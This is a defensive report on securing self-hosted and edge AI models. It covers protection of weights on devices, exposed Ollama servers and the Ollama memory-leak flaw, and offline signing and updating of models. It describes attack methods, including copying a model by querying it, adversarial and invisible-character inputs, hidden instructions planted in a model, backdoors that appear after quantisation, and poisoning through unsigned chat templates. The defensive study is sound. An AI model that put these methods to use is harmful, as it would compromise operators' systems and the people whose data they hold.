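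A device could choose a new order and new multipliers each time it starts, or for each inference. An attacker who averages thousands of recordings would then mix measurements of different weights. But if the device changes them only at startup, the attacker can still collect many recordings before the next restart.

Reshuffling does not stop an attacker from copying the model by querying it. The attacker can show a camera many images, record the outputs and train a substitute on them. Both versions in the table output 57 and 23, so the attacker gets the same training data from either. For the same reason, an adversarial example that works on the original also works on the reshuffled model.

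Even against physical measurements, reshuffling is weaker than masking, because each weight keeps its sign and the same neurons stay active in new positions. It can also fail on real models. Some use ReLU6, which caps values at 6, so the 20 in the table would become 6 and the output would be 29 instead of 57. Integer weights can overflow or lose precision. Because the weights keep changing, the simple checksum comparison in the AICM's MDS-08 no longer works, so an auditor would have to check the approved original and the program that reshuffles it.

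### Binding a model to one device

The simplest way to bind a model to a device is to encrypt the model file with a key that only that device's hardware can use. Like disk encryption on a server, this protects only the stored copy.

Locking schemes try to make the weights useless without a secret. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes one called NNSplitter, which alters selected weights so that the model performs badly. The information needed to restore it stays in a TEE, which therefore stores much less than a whole model.

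HPNN, another locking scheme, makes a model work correctly only with a secret key in the device's hardware. According to Oesch and colleagues, later researchers recovered information about the key without reading it from the hardware. They used the locked model's structure and weights, along with the output scores it returned for their queries. A camera that reports only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" gives an attacker less information, so owners should turn off detailed scores that nobody needs.

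Oesch and colleagues distinguish between copying a locked model, recovering usable weights from it and continuing to query the device. A lock may prevent copying but still allow the other two, so vendors should specify which of the three they tested. Claims about newer products need similar care. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration of OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

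### Planning for a stolen model

Even a manufacturer that controls both hardware and software cannot count on keeping its models secret. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) describes recovering 155 loadable models from 855 compiled packages on a test device and in Apple's firmware. The researchers used publicly available firmware and a public jailbreak, which removes software restrictions. They could then test altered inputs as often as they liked. Inserting invisible characters changed 13 of 20 results from the best-performing text-message filter.

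The owner of a fleet should therefore limit what a thief can do with one device, starting by giving each device its own credentials with narrow permissions. A camera needs to upload its own alerts and fetch its own updates, but it does not need to read another camera's recordings.

Separate credentials do not stop adversarial examples, so the owner could also give each camera a different model. Researchers have trained groups of models to have different weaknesses, but they designed those groups to work together on each input. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether this training helps a fleet in which each device runs only one of the models.

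Two studies from October 2026, by overlapping teams, tested less resource-intensive ways to vary a model. In both, an attacker extracts the model from one device, uses it to create adversarial images and tries them on other devices. The defence rates below are the share of those attacks that failed.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeilNN, which adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, slightly changes the weights, and splits, merges or inserts layers. At moderate strength, it stopped an average of 49.19% of attacks across five methods and reduced accuracy by an average of 3.29%. Retraining the model also helped, though somewhat less. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs, stopped none of the attacks because every device still had the same model.

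The second study, *Mind Your Boundaries* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), developed BMO, which needs no retraining. BMO treats each row of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction, adds random noise to the largest parts of the direction, and then rescales the row to its original length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If noise changes the 0.8 to 0.9, rescaling to length 5 gives about (2.77, 4.16). Keeping the lengths is meant to preserve normal answers, while changing the directions is meant to move the category boundaries that adversarial examples exploit.

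BMO stopped an average of 68.68% of attacks, compared with 22.32% for the best existing defence tested, and reduced accuracy by 1.08%. The average was only 60.98% in the noise range that the paper calls optimal. Under a particularly strong attack, BMO stopped 89.76% of attempts on a small MobileNet model that recognised handwritten digits, but only 38.72% on a MobileViT model that classified ImageNet photographs, which are closer to street camera images.

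These averages do not show that BMO is better than VeilNN. An attack in the BMO study succeeded only if the model chose the wrong category the attacker wanted, while any wrong answer counted in the VeilNN study, which is easier to achieve. BMO remained effective in 16-bit form, but the Edge TPU requires 8-bit weights, which may respond differently.

Both defences become much weaker if the original model leaks. With VeilNN, attacks succeeded 45.51% of the time when based on another device's model and 80.03% when based on the original. With BMO at full strength, the corresponding figures were 10.67% and 54.01%. The owner therefore has to guard the original and never install it on a device.

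An attacker who captures enough devices may be able to approximate the original model. If each device's weights have independent noise, averaging the weights from 25 devices reduces the noise to about a fifth. VeilNN rearranges layers partly to make it harder to compare weights across devices. Oesch and colleagues recommend reporting how attack success changes with the number of captured devices, which would help an owner judge how many cameras can go missing before the risk becomes unacceptable.

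In the earlier example of 10,000 devices, extraction cost $50,000 and the attacker broke even at 500 devices. If the failure rates applied evenly across the fleet, VeilNN would leave about 5,100 devices vulnerable and BMO about 3,100, so the attacker would still make a profit of about $460,000 with VeilNN or $260,000 with BMO. Diversity alone would have to stop 95% of attacks to remove the profit.

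Varying the models also creates work for the owner. Every variant needs its own checksum and accuracy test, and the owner has to produce and check a new set of variants for each update. If a camera misses a pedestrian, investigators have to examine the variant that was running on it.

### Proving where a stolen model came from

A watermark is a hidden mark that helps an owner prove a model is theirs. The owner can embed it in the weights or train the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret input. Tracing a leak to its source requires a different mark on each device, because a mark shared by the whole fleet identifies only the vendor.

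A useful watermark must survive fine-tuning and attempts to remove it by comparing several copies, and it must not implicate the wrong device. *SoK* describes THEMIS, a tool that can watermark models already deployed on phones by rebuilding them in a form that allows changes. A thief with similar tools could alter the model too, so the owner should keep dated records of each original mark. Even a durable watermark helps only if the owner can find and examine the stolen model.

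### Comparing the methods

The table uses the attacker profiles defined earlier. No method here is reliable protection against laboratory access.

| Method | Attacker it answers | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model in a TEE | Software control; some device capture | Slower inference; work to separate public and private parts | Exposed layers may reveal enough for a copy; physical signals remain |
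| Whole model in a TEE | Software control; some device capture | Up to 50 times slower without an accelerator; slow loading | Physical attacks; copying by query |
| Masking | Device capture with side-channel measurements | 4.7 to 5.4 times the area-delay cost in one set of designs | Any unmasked step; copying by query |
| Shuffling | Device capture with side-channel measurements | Lower than masking | The attacker may recover the order |
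| Several versions of each layer | Device capture with side-channel measurements, on an unmodified chip | Model size and running time grow with each version | More measurements; fault attacks |
| Reshuffling weights | Device capture, if the attacker averages many measurements | Extra computation; works only with suitable layers | Copying by query; adversarial examples |
| Encryption or locking tied to one device | Device capture, if the attacker copies stored files | A separate key for every device | Weights in use; clues to the key in a locked model; continued queries |
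| Separate credentials | An attacker who has extracted one device's credentials | Issuing, tracking and revoking credentials | Shared software flaws; adversarial examples |
| Different models on different devices | An attacker who has extracted one model | About 1% to 3% of accuracy in the two studies; testing every variant | About a third to a half of attacks still worked on average, and more if the original leaked |
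| Watermarks | An attacker who sells or publishes a stolen model | Marking each copy and keeping records | Private use of the model; removal of the mark |

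## What goes wrong when organisations run their own model servers?

Recovering weights with a probe or an interposer takes skill, equipment and access to the hardware, but many operators have exposed their models by connecting a server to the internet with no password. The best-documented example is Ollama, a free program that downloads open models and runs them on the user's machine. Applications send it questions through an API, an interface for other software. According to Ollama's documentation, the local API does not require authentication, so anyone who can reach it can use it.

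### What the scans found

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published the most detailed study, *Silent Brothers*, in January 2026 with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 hosts (machines with a public internet address) running Ollama in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were transient, and the researchers saw 36% of them only once. They saw about 23,000 hosts (13%) more than 100 times each, and these accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, averaging roughly 240 per host. These persistent hosts matter most for security because an attacker can keep returning to them.

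More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, meaning the model can generate a request for an action such as a database search. SentinelLABS considers tools without authentication the most severe risk in its data. However, the percentage probably overstates the danger, because it reflects what the models support, not which tools anyone had connected. Ollama returns the model's request to the calling application, which carries it out, so a stranger who queries a bare Ollama server would also have to supply the tools.

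The danger is greater when the application itself is open to outsiders. *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* (Marr), a survey by the security company Intruder, found 92 open installations of Flowise, a program for building AI agents. One offered tools for writing files and running code, and another stored many credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but a visitor might still have been able to use them through the agent's tools.

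Marr's team searched public records of web certificates for addresses that began with words such as "ai" or "llm" and found more than 5,200 Ollama servers. It then sent the word "Hello" to those that listed a model, and 1,652 servers, about 31% of all those found, replied.

The other 69% may also have lacked a working login. A stranger could already see their list of models, and a model can fail to reply because the machine is overloaded. Marr also compares the 31% with the 18% that Cisco found in September 2025 and sees an upward trend. But Cisco found its servers through Shodan, a search engine for connected machines, so the difference could come from sampling alone.

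### Why the counts range from thousands to 300,000

Other researchers have counted Ollama servers in different ways. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) queried FOFA, another search engine for connected machines. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted the hosts visible on one day and then tested them. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) lists the countries and networks where the servers were. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory about a flaw in Ollama, gives a total but does not explain how it was reached. The most recent count is by the security company Rapid7, as reported in Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

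| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 | Matching entries in a search engine |
| Censys | September 2025 | 21,100 | Hosts seen on one day |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 | The same hosts without likely decoys |
| Censys | September 2025 | 1,500 | Hosts whose model answered a question |
| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once in 293 days |
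| LeakIX | February 2026 | About 12,000 | Open servers |
| Marr | 2026 | 1,652 of more than 5,200 | Servers with AI-related names that answered |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | An estimate of servers on the internet |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers |

Much of the spread comes from how long each study observed hosts. SentinelLABS's 7.23 million sightings over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host at most once a day, the daily average of hosts is close to the 21,100 that Censys saw in a single day, and the two studies may well describe the same population. The long-run total also grows because a machine on a home connection can appear as a new host whenever its address changes.

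The counts are also inflated by honeypots, fake servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys noticed that over 70% of the Ollama hosts in one Amazon network offered 49 or more services each, while none at the hosting company Hetzner offered more than 26. Censys cut its total by half when it removed every host with more than 45 services, and SentinelLABS does not mention using such a filter.

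Some methods count too few servers. Hou and colleagues searched for Ollama only on its usual port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections, but over a quarter of the servers in the Censys study used a different port.

The counts also use different definitions of "open". *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login. This is compatible with Marr's 31%, because a server that requires no login can still fail to respond.

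The most plausible range for the number of Ollama servers open at any one time is about 7,700 to 12,000, which covers the Rapid7 and LeakIX counts and the Censys count without decoys. Comparing these three counts cannot reveal a trend, but Censys has also measured exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds, which grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Exposure of industrial control systems rose by only 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

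### Who runs the exposed servers?

Many of these machines are rented from cloud and hosting companies rather than kept on-premise. In one of SentinelLABS's classifications, the largest cloud companies hosted 32% of them, and telecom and residential networks another 32%. In the LeakIX count, Amazon and three smaller hosting companies accounted for about 4,100 of the 12,000. The operator of a rented machine has to secure the model server much as an on-premise operator would, but the provider handles physical security.

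Others are in people's homes. It is hard to know how many, since a small clinic on an ordinary broadband line looks like a household. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method.

A scanner on the public internet also cannot reach a server behind a hospital's firewall, so well-run internal servers never enter the data. Nobody knows how many of these servers exist, so nobody can calculate what share of self-hosted servers is exposed. The scans therefore provide no evidence that on-premise systems are less secure on average than hosted ones. They are useful for identifying specific mistakes and measuring how long they last.

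### What strangers do with an open server

People quickly find model servers that are open to the internet. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and two similar products and went online in late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything, and roughly three-quarters of all requests were for information, such as which models were available.

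Rapid7 found traces of the same activity by strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 real servers it studied (54.8%), according to Cornelißen. On 3,091, the model list contained marker names that nobody running a normal service would choose. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address, which lets whoever controls that address know that the server accepts commands and can make outside connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, so those servers' owners had apparently not checked their model lists for five months.

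On 55 servers, the list contained encoded paths to sensitive files, including password files. These entries show that the attackers wanted the files, but Rapid7 has no proof that they obtained them.

Sometimes the attacker only wants free computing. Sysdig described a case from June 2026 in which someone found an open Ollama server and used its model to power an attack tool, without needing to exploit a software flaw. Unlike a hosted service, the server did not limit usage or bill for it.

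Ollama can also pass requests to larger models in its own cloud, and 79% of the servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one of these models. If the owner has signed in, strangers could use that account and the owner may be billed. Rapid7 did not test how many owners had signed in.

Open servers also put model weights at risk. LeakIX found that some of the exposed models were proprietary and fine-tuned, and Hou and colleagues list model theft as a possible consequence. A TEE would not prevent this theft if the approved software inside it lets a stranger export the model.

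### Is Ollama open by default?

Published accounts contradict each other on whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. Cyera says that it accepts connections on all network interfaces, and Hou and colleagues also describe it as public by default, but SentinelLABS says that it accepts connections only from the same machine.

Ollama's documentation supports SentinelLABS's account. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, an address other computers cannot reach. An administrator can change this with one setting, OLLAMA_HOST, and the value 0.0.0.0 opens the server on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses.

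Docker probably explains much of the disagreement. It is a popular tool for running programs in containers, which package each program with everything it needs and separate it from other programs on the machine. Cornelißen explains that the Docker command in Ollama's instructions makes the port reachable from outside. Blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help because Docker routes traffic around it. An administrator could therefore follow the official instructions, turn on the firewall and still run a public server. Telling Docker to publish the port only on 127.0.0.1 fixes this, although in versions before 28.0.0, computers on the same local network segment could sometimes still reach the port.

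Other software can also expose a model server to attack. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's agent software, CVE-2026-65105, that exposed Ollama on Windows computers to unauthenticated access. Attackers could then give a model hidden instructions that would affect every later conversation.

So the default address is safe, but once someone changes it, no login protects the server. Marr's survey suggests that a built-in login makes a large difference. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with Ollama, requires an account by default, and only 24 of more than 12,000 exposed installations (0.2%) lacked authentication. The comparison is rough, since people expect a chat website to have a login and may take more care over it, but administrators' care alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.2% and 31%.

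### A fix without a warning

CVE-2026-7482 is a flaw in the part of Ollama that reads model files. Each file includes a figure for how much data it contains, and vulnerable versions used that figure without checking it. If the figure was too large, the server read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory, which is called an out-of-bounds read. The flaw affects all versions before 0.17.1, according to the official description quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

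The leaked memory could contain users' questions, the model's standing instructions, and environment variables, which often hold passwords and API keys for other systems. An attacker needed access to the server's API but no login. Cyera, whose researchers found the flaw, rates its severity 9.1 out of 10. In a hospital, the leaked text could include anything ward staff had recently pasted into the model.

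The dates come mostly from GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a vulnerability database's copy of Cyera's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama shares a fix, and Cyera confirms that it works |
| 26 February | Cyera warns that users will not see the urgency unless Ollama labels the release as a security fix |
| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE, which runs the CVE system, for an identifier |
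| 28 April | Echo, another organisation that can assign identifiers, assigns one |
| 1 May | The CVE entry becomes public |

According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), Ollama released version 0.17.1 on 25 February. The fix was therefore available for 65 days before the vulnerability had a public CVE identifier. During that time, vulnerability scanners that rely on CVE entries could not have flagged the old version. Ollama's code is public, so a capable attacker could have found the change by comparing the two versions.

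A hospital that installs every new release on the first Monday of the month would have installed the fix on 2 March without knowing that it mattered. One that updates only when its scanner raises an alarm would have stayed vulnerable until at least May.

Nobody appears to have published how many operators have installed the fix. Rapid7 could not tell which versions its 7,675 servers were running. The closest evidence concerns other software. In Marr's sample of installations of one unnamed AI tool, over 90% had serious known flaws. A week later, a new flaw had emerged and none was fully patched.

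Ollama's update process raises some concern. On macOS and Windows, it downloads updates automatically and the user restarts it to apply them. On Linux, which most servers run, someone has to rerun the installation script. On 10 May, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the updater had unpatched flaws.

### Flaws below the model server

In a hosted service, the provider also maintains the software beneath the model server. A hospital running its own server could easily overlook part of that software, such as Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. A critical flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which Nvidia fixed in July 2025, could let a malicious container take control of the whole machine. The flaw was most dangerous for cloud companies, which run different customers' containers on the same machine. A hospital runs only containers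 it has chosen, but one malicious download could have given an attacker access to every department's data on the server.

Servers' management controllers have had serious flaws too. CVE-2024-54085 affected controller firmware from AMI, which several server manufacturers use, and let attackers bypass the login. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited. Fixing such a flaw requires new firmware from the server's manufacturer, and updating Ollama or the operating system doesn't help.

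### Replacing the missing controls

Each of these failures corresponds to something that a hosted service does for its customers.

| Failure | What a provider does | Local replacement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reaches the model can use it | Checks credentials on every request | A login in front of the model server, with separate credentials for each application | Send a request without credentials; it should fail |
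| Strangers can reach the server | Keeps model servers on a private network | An internal address, a firewall that blocks by default, and a virtual private network (VPN) for remote staff | Try to connect from outside |
| Nobody remembers the server | Tracks every machine | An inventory with an owner for each server, including rented and test machines | Compare it with network scans and cloud invoices |
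| Attackers can reach the management controller | Separates administration from ordinary traffic | A management network that only administrators can enter | Try to connect from a ward computer |
| A fix exists but nobody installs it | Patches the service centrally | A named owner and a deputy for each layer, from the model server to the firmware | Compare installed versions with the latest releases |

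Ollama doesn't provide a login, so the usual solution is to put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives each request and forwards only those it accepts. The example configuration in Ollama's documentation forwards every request, so an administrator who copies it still has to add authentication.

The proxy should also limit what each application can do. Ollama uses the same API for asking questions and for creating, copying and deleting models, but a ward's application only needs to ask questions. If the proxy had blocked model creation for ordinary users, they could not have triggered CVE-2026-7482 through it, even on an unpatched server. This matters inside a hospital because an internet-facing firewall does not stop an infected reception computer from reaching the proxy.

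Cornelißen also recommends limiting outgoing connections to the model sources that the organisation uses, which makes it harder to load a model from an attacker's address. Similar restrictions make it harder to send stolen data out. An organisation that uses only local models can also turn off Ollama's cloud features so that nobody can incur charges through them.

To test from outside, an administrator can use a phone's mobile connection to request the model list from the server's public address. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open. If nothing comes back, the administrator still has to check the other ports, IPv6 addresses and any tunnels that colleagues have set up. Over a quarter of the servers in the Censys study were on unusual ports, so testing only the standard one could easily give false reassurance.

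If nobody at the hospital can explain a model on the list, the hospital needs to do more than delete it. Cornelißen advises disconnecting the server, preserving the logs and disk, replacing every credential the server could have exposed, and rebuilding the server from scratch. The hospital would also have to check any document store connected to the model, and European data protection law may give it only 72 hours to report a breach.

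The patch owner's job is harder to test than a login because a missed patch goes unnoticed until someone exploits it. As the 65-day gap shows, the owner should follow the release notes for each layer and install routine updates on a schedule, without waiting for a security alert. On an isolated network, the owner also needs a safe way to bring updates in.

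## How are models and updates checked, delivered and withdrawn offline?

An air-gapped hospital gets its models on a drive that someone carries in. Suppose it wants the same 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on its isolated server and on the computers in its 40 ambulances, which connect over the mobile network when they have a signal. The hospital has to test, install and eventually retire the model itself, which the provider would do if this were a hosted service.

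### The route of one model file

Staff start at an import workstation, which has an internet connection but no link to the isolated network. They then test the model on a staging machine, a copy of the live server that holds no patient data and has no outside connection.

| Step | What happens | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Staff fetch a specific version and record its hash | A damaged file, if the publisher lists the correct hash | A bad file that someone uploaded with a matching hash |
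| Format and malware scan | The workstation rejects formats that can run code and scans the rest | Hidden code and known malware | Harmful behaviour in the weights |
| Signature check | A tool compares every file with the publisher's signed list | Changes since signing; impostors | Anything wrong before signing; a stolen signing key |
| Staging test | Staff run the model with the live server's software | Crashes, slow responses, poor answers | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the test |
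| Transfer | Two people carry the approved drive in; ambulances download the file | Swapped or added files, if the receiving machine checks a signature | Flaws in the software that reads the drive or download |
| Check at load | The machine recomputes the hashes just before loading | Changes to the stored file | Changes in memory after loading |
| Activation | One ward and a few ambulances switch first | Problems that appear only in real use | Rare failures |
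| Rollback | The machine returns to the previous version | A failed installation | Harm done before anyone noticed |

The hash should stay the same between steps unless staff deliberately change the file. If they scan one copy and install another, the scan is no evidence about the installed copy.

### Why some model files can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can import and call functions, so just loading a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code. Safetensors and GGUF, two newer formats, store data in a fixed layout instead. They are much safer, but the programs that read them can still have bugs, as Ollama's memory leak showed.

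Pickle remains common on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created there in the year to June 2026. Older repositories add to the exposure. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers often keep the pickle file after adding a Safetensors version, so staff should download only the files they need.

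Scanners look for dangerous instructions without running them, but they can flag harmless models or fail to reach a verdict. In one test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on 135 artificial cases, 70 of them malicious. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached one in only 67 cases and didn't finish scanning 48 of the malicious ones. ModelAudit caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless cases, many of which contained custom instructions that a cautious reviewer might also question.

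An import procedure that accepts any file that raises no warning would have let those 48 through, so an unfinished scan has to count as a failure. Qin and colleagues' own scanner did better. It missed none of 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, but they built the benchmark themselves.

The simplest policy is to refuse pickle files. If a model exists only in that format, staff can convert it to Safetensors on a disposable machine with no network connection, then wipe the machine.

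### What a signature covers

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for signing models. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes. The signature is a separate file, so the model does not change. The hospital's tool verifies the signature, recomputes each hash and compares it with the signed list. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends running these checks straight after download and again just before loading.

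The list should cover every file in the release. Besides the weights, these include configuration files and often a chat template, which adds fixed text around each question before the model processes it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits templates and other files outside the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents that attack.

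Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with the OMS format since March 2025. IBM publishes instructions for verifying its Granite models, and the command includes the expected signer's email address. Anyone can sign a model under their own name, so a valid signature does not show that IBM made the model unless the tool also checks who signed it.

### When the signed file is not the file that runs

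The hospital's 4-bit copy is a quantised model, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the original publisher often does the quantising, and the publisher's signature covers only the full-precision weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories to see whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation and check that it produced an identical file. None recorded enough information for an outsider to do this reliably.

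The missing information can be small. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied a compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, both of which the published descriptions left out. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a machine with an ordinary x86 processor. The exception was the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the file the hospital wants.

The hospital can avoid the problem by downloading the publisher's original weights, verifying them and quantising them itself. It should record the software version and settings, and keep the calibration file, which contains statistics that guide the rounding. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one calibration file instead of reusing the published one, 141 of the resulting model's 335 blocks of weights changed.

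Quantising the model changes its hash, so the hospital has to sign the new file with its own key. This also simplifies the offline check, because the server and ambulances need only the hospital's public key. But anyone who steals the private key can sign a model that every machine will accept. The hospital should keep the private key in a hardware security module and require two people for each signature. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should be able to sign releases for the fleet.

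### Proof of origin and hidden backdoors

A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature and every hash will still be correct even if the publisher's own staff or training data introduced a backdoor. Microsoft likewise says that proof of where data came from does not make it safe for an AI system to interpret. A publisher can also sign a statement that its model achieved a certain test score, but the signature only makes the publisher accountable for that statement.

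Oesch and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests are the main way to detect a backdoor in an official release. The hospital has to run them on the quantised file, because testing only the original would miss harmful behaviour that appears after quantisation. Liu and Tsai cite an attack called *Mind the Gap*, which prepares full-precision weights to produce such behaviour when they are quantised normally.

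Even tests on the right file can miss a backdoor if none of them includes its trigger, and the same tests can miss it again after deployment.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for AI systems' bills of materials in May. For each model, these include the producer, version, hash, licence and lineage (the earlier models it derives from). They supplement the general requirements for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

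Lineage is useful when someone finds a flaw in a widely used base model. Fine-tuned or quantised versions of that model have different hashes and often different names, so a search for the original file would miss them.

Publishers rarely supply enough information to check their models offline. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports an average completeness of 54 out of 100 for bills generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models. Of these bills, 73% listed a licence and 39% listed datasets, but only 211 bills had a meaningful description. Some fields, such as intended use, were empty in every bill, which may be due as much to the tool that generated the bills as to the publishers.

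The hospital should therefore add its own entries, including the hash of the file it runs, how it quantised the model and which machines hold a copy.

### Checking a signature without a connection

Many publishers sign with Sigstore, a free service that replaces long-lived signing keys with a login. The signer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts minutes. After the signer uses it, Sigstore records the signing in Rekor, a public transparency log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The log entry shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid, so the signature can still be verified long after the certificate expires.

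An isolated site cannot query the log, but it can carry in the evidence. GitHub gives a procedure for files signed on its platform, and the same method works for models:

1. On a connected machine, staff download the signature bundle, which contains the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry.
2. They download the trusted root, a file of public keys for checking the certificate and the log.
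3. They carry both files in, along with the signed file and the verification tool.
4. Inside, the tool checks everything against the trusted root.

Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* describes a similar check for container images, the form in which model-serving software often arrives.

The trusted root file has no expiry date. GitHub warns that staff will not know about any keys revoked since they downloaded it, and recommends including a fresh copy with every import. An old copy also cannot verify signatures made after Sigstore changes its keys, which usually happens a few times a year. If a publisher uses ordinary certificates instead, staff have to import the certificate authority's latest revocation list.

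GitHub's offline command compares the repository name with the one in the certificate, but it cannot detect whether a different repository has since taken that name. Staff should also compare the repository's permanent ID.

The verification tools need updating too. Sigstore added support for its redesigned log in version 2.6.0 of Cosign, its tool for container images, so a site with an older version may reject a valid signature. Staff should also test the procedure with the network cable unplugged. In *Pre-PEP discussion*, a developer of Sigstore's Python tool acknowledged that its offline option did not yet cover updates to the trusted root, and was working on a fix.

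### Installing an update without losing the device

An ambulance computer needs an update manifest to check whether a model suits its hardware, because a signature on the model doesn't show this. The manifest is a signed description that the device reads before installing anything. RFC 9124, published by the IETF in 2022, sets out what a manifest should contain, including the type of device, the update's size and hash, any other components it needs, and a sequence number that increases with each release.

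Oesch and colleagues want the manifest to cover the model, its preprocessing, the software that runs it and the accelerator's settings. A camera that combines a new model with old image-scaling code could give wrong answers even though every file is genuine.

The sequence number protects against rollback. An older release still has a valid signature, so an attacker could offer it to a device to bring back an old flaw. The device therefore stores the highest sequence number it has accepted and refuses any release with a lower one.

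This protection is weaker for a device that has been offline. An ambulance computer on release 12 would still accept a flawed release 15, even if the current release is 20. RFC 9124 therefore allows manifests to expire, but the device then needs a clock that an attacker cannot set back.

Two-slot updates let a device recover from a failed installation. The device runs from slot A while it writes the new version to slot B. It then restarts from B on trial and keeps the new version if it passes a self-test. If B hangs, a hardware timer restarts the device from A. A power cut during the download does no harm because A is untouched. The device needs storage for two copies, about 9.4 GB for the hospital's model.

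The device should raise its stored sequence number only after the trial succeeds, because otherwise it would reject its own fallback. To return to an older model later, the hospital can issue that model in a new manifest with a higher number.

A self-test may not detect a model that runs normally but gives worse answers, which is one reason to release updates in stages. A larger first group is more likely to reveal rare failures. If an update disables one device in 500, a pilot on 100 cameras has an 18% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), while a pilot on 1,000 has an 86% chance. In a fleet of 10,000, the same update would disable about 20 cameras. The pilot should include devices with old hardware and poor connections, and the next stage should wait until the slowest devices have reported.

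### How long a fleet update takes

Download time is the file size in bits divided by the link speed. LTE-M and LTE Cat 1, two mobile standards for connected devices, have nominal maximum download speeds of about 1 and 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), but real speeds are usually lower. The sizes below are approximate. The hospital's file takes up more than half a byte per weight because it also stores scaling factors and keeps some layers at higher precision.

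| Model | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V3, an image model, 8-bit | 5.4 MB | 43 seconds | 4 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 0.5 GB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4-bit | 4.7 GB | 10 hours | 63 minutes | 6 minutes |
| The GLM model that Peng and colleagues ran | 465 GB | 43 days | 4 days | 10 hours |

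When a whole fleet updates, a shared link can be the bottleneck. If all 40 ambulances download the model separately at 10 Mbit/s each, they finish in about an hour. If they return to the depot and share one 100 Mbit/s line, downloading the combined 188 GB takes just over four hours. The hospital could avoid this by downloading the file to the depot once and copying it to the ambulances over the local network.

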